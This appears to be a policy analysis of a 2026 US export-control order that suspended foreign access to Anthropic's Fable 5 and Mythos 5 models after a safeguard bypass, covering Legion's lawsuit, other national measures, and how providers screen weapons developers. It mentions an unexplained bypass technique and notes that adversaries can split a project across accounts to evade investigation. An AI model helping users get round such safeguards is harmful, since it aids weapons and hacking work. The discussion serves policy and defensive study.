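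Commerce normally imposes export controls by publishing a list of items that need a licence and the destinations this applies to. It can also privately send a single company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for particular exports from that moment on. According to Just Security, Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular customers, and public restrictions often follow.

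Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the letter to Anthropic. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a provision of the EAR, the dual-use export rules, that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

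Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services. But it knows of no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. It also points out that the EAR apply controls to technology that is "required" for some other item, and Commerce did not tell Anthropic which item that was. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but the word did not refer to AI.

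Commerce also treated remote use of a model as an export, which is a separate legal dispute. Mayer Brown suggests a narrower reading, in which Commerce was targeting the models' harmful outputs rather than claiming authority over AI models in general. But Commerce enforced the order by withholding all of the models' outputs, including harmless ones.

The secrecy is easier to defend than the breadth, because publishing the details of a weakness would have helped people exploit it. But Commerce could have explained its legal reasoning and its standard for acting without describing the technique. Its silence also encouraged suspicion about its motives. Just Security notes that some people thought the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February.

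Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that if a narrow bypass were reason enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one, because nobody knows how to make safeguards perfect. This is a good argument against a general rule, but a weaker defence of Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A government could reasonably ask for stronger safeguards on such a model than on others.

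### Legion's lawsuit

One customer, Legion, sued the government on 23 June, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. It asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and said it would also ask the judge to block enforcement in the meantime. It argued that it would permanently lose ground to competitors during the suspension.

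Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US, claiming that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). No judge ruled on the claim. Legion dropped the case once foreign users had access again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

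HSF Kramer concludes that a company may get a better result, and get it sooner, by working with the government than by suing it. That is probably right for a company that wants its product back on sale. But if every affected company settles, the courts will never decide how far Commerce's authority goes, and Commerce can send another such letter at any time.

### How withholding advice differs from withholding goods

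A service is easier to withdraw than equipment. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide at a few hours' notice and later restored it, whereas a manufacturer can't recall a machine tool from a foreign factory. But Anthropic couldn't take back the advice the model had already given. Anyone who used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June kept the code and explanations it gave them, just as the Yemeni rocket team kept its simulation toolkit after Anthropic banned the team.

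Exporters of goods also usually know what their product does and who is buying it. Anthropic's models could help with almost any task, and the company did not know its customers' nationalities, so Americans lost access too. The order also cut off the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, so for a while an ally knew less about the dangers that worried the US government.

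Checking the account holder would solve only part of this problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warns that many companies build models into internal tools and agents that send requests automatically. A foreign employee could use a controlled model through one of these without knowing it, and the employer might then be responsible for a deemed export.

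The order would have been ineffective against weapons work, because the users in Anthropic's six weapons cases worked with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which it did not restrict. It would not have interrupted the Russian drone team, which began in mid-May. Commerce had picked the models that were best at hacking, but a weapons team can do a lot with a model that is only moderately good at it.

Tech Policy Press describes two tests for deciding which models to control. A government can ask whether a model adds much to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, or it can control any model with a sensitive ability, regardless of the alternatives. Anthropic's findings about weaker models would have counted heavily against the order under the first test but would not have mattered under the second, which would allow controls on nearly every frontier model.

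The main argument for the broader test is that a government can't take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. This argument is convincing for published weights but less so for a hosted model, which the provider can still switch off. The narrower test seems better for weapons engineering, but it is harder to apply because agencies would have to know what every rival model can do, and Tech Policy Press doubts that they have the technical capacity.

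Anthropic has since proposed a way to score the severity of any bypass, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score depends on how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily other people could find the technique. The first criterion is close to uplift. The June case would have scored low by this standard, which calls for some caution because Anthropic proposed the standard on the day its own dispute ended.

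### Other government measures

None of the other recent measures restricts what a model may tell a foreign user.

| Measure | What it covers | Does it reach a model's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| US order to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | All foreign use of two models | Yes, every answer, harmless or not |
| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | Voluntary government review of models before release | No |
| Chinese draft controls, October 2026 | Exports of 23 AI technologies, including deploying restricted models abroad | No |
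| US Commerce rule, November 2026 | Chips for data centres that serve Chinese and some other companies, and the manufacture of advanced chips | No |

President Trump signed the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), ten days before the letter to Anthropic. It told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A model that wrote excellent missile software but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order also rules out using these provisions to create compulsory licensing.

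The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the scheme could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. HSF Kramer doubts that the scheme is voluntary. Anthropic had shown the government its model before release and received the export order anyway. Later that month, according to press reports that HSF Kramer cites, the administration asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organisations first. After these events, developers may not feel free to refuse a review. But the reviewers would be looking for hacking risks, so any effect on weapons advice would be incidental.

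The November rule on computing power is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Johnson reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) that Commerce wants to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. Commerce issued the rule without asking for comments first.

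According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", Commerce's measure of a chip's power. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

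The rule's threshold is low for training a frontier model but far above what someone needs to get advice from one. A weapons team could run a large open-weight model on a few dozen of the chips the rule covers, or fewer. A data centre with few other customers from the restricted countries could rent the team those chips without crossing the threshold, although other export rules on military customers might still apply. The rule could therefore slow the development of China's next models while doing little to stop people from using the current ones.

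The chip-design part affects factories. A factory that receives an advanced chip design from a company that Commerce has not approved must presume that the chip is a restricted one for data centres. The November rule gives the factory fewer ways to show that it is not, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. A Chinese company that designs an advanced chip with help from AI agents may now find it harder to get a foreign factory to make it.

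Commerce also used the November rule to remove the Biden administration's control on model weights, introduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) finds that the rule narrows but does not entirely overturn the department's old position that remote use of software is not an export. Commerce therefore does not seem to have made the June letter's approach a general rule.

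China's commerce ministry took the opposite approach to that letter on remote access. AsiaOne reported in October 2026 that the ministry's draft controls cover deploying restricted models overseas but exempt access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. A foreign weapons team could still ask a Chinese company's chatbot for help, or use any Chinese model whose weights are already public. The ministry listed preventing misuse as one of its aims, but these exemptions leave that almost entirely to the companies.

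### What providers do

Companies that run closed models have several ways to keep weapons developers out. The simplest is a rule in the terms of use, which gives a company grounds to close an account but does not stop people who ignore it. Regional bans are a little stronger. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, yet three of its six weapons cases involved users there or users with links to Chinese institutions.

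Identity checks would make such bans harder to evade. During the June suspension, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to help it comply. A company with such data might be able to keep serving Americans if it received a similar order. But the data would not show what a person is working on, and Gowadia was a US citizen when he designed a missile nozzle for China.

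Anthropic also trains its models to decline dangerous requests, runs classifiers during conversations and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. It keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so that investigators can examine it. It says this has hurt it with customers, since many businesses don't want a supplier to store their work.

After finding weapons developers among its users, Anthropic added classifiers that detect and block requests related to weapons development. It expects them to be imperfect because the engineering is dual-use, but would rather have a filter it can improve than no filter. It has not said how much weapons work the classifiers catch or how much ordinary engineering they block.

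### When harmless and dangerous requests look the same

Civilians and weapons builders could ask a model the same question, word for word, and the best answer could be the same for both. A crop-spraying drone and an attack drone both need software that works out their position from imperfect instruments. A camera drone that follows a cyclist and a drone that hunts a car both have to keep a moving object in view. A student rocket club may want to know why its last flight went off course, as the cell in Yemen did. No classifier can tell such users apart by examining a single request, because the difference lies in what they will do next.

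Hacking is somewhat easier to police than the development of weapons software. Defenders and attackers both look for vulnerabilities, but few people outside security work need a model to build a complete attack on a computer system. Much weapons software has no comparable final stage that sets it apart from civilian software. For example, a drone may become a weapon because it carries an explosive, which its software may handle like any other payload.

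A provider can learn more from an account's whole history than from one message. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one account in 100,000 belongs to a weapons team, and that a certain kind of request is three times as likely to come from such a team as from another customer. Each clue of this strength multiplies the odds by three:

odds after *n* clues = (1/99,999) × 3ⁿ

After one clue, the chance that the account belongs to a weapons team is still only 3 in 100,000, far too low to justify blocking it. The chance rises to about 37% after ten clues, which is easily high enough to justify human review.

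The calculation assumes that the clues are independent, but they would not be. A student rocket club would produce many of them together, so the true chance would be lower. An adversary can also spread a project over several accounts. Still, the example shows why account investigations can find cases that a filter on single requests has to let through. But investigations take time, and the user may have the finished code before one is complete.

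Strict safeguards can also obstruct harmless work, as Fable 5's did. Anthropic deliberately set the model's hacking classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, with a much larger safety margin than for any earlier model. Users complained that the safeguards were too broad. To satisfy the government, Anthropic then trained another classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledges that this classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

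When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, Anthropic passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. This works for hacking because the weaker model is much less dangerous there. It would work less well for weapons, since the people in the weapons cases were already using Opus and smaller related models. A classifier for weapons work more or less has to refuse outright, so each mistake does more harm to the drone company or student it blocks.

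Some of the people wrongly blocked would be those the US government wants to help. Engineers in allied countries lawfully build drones and air defences, and a provider cannot tell from a request for guidance software which army will use it. In its restricted release of Mythos 5, Anthropic gave vetted organisations a less guarded model and everybody else a more guarded one. A provider could reduce this problem by doing the same for weapons-related engineering, with fuller help for companies and laboratories it has vetted. Small firms and independent engineers would probably find it hardest to get approval, and some would turn to open-weight models.

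Better account screening would also not affect a model that an adversary builds itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the most dangerous model may be one "trained in secret and handed only to the People's Liberation Army". The November rule on computing power is more relevant to such a model than any classifier, identity check or ban on foreign users.
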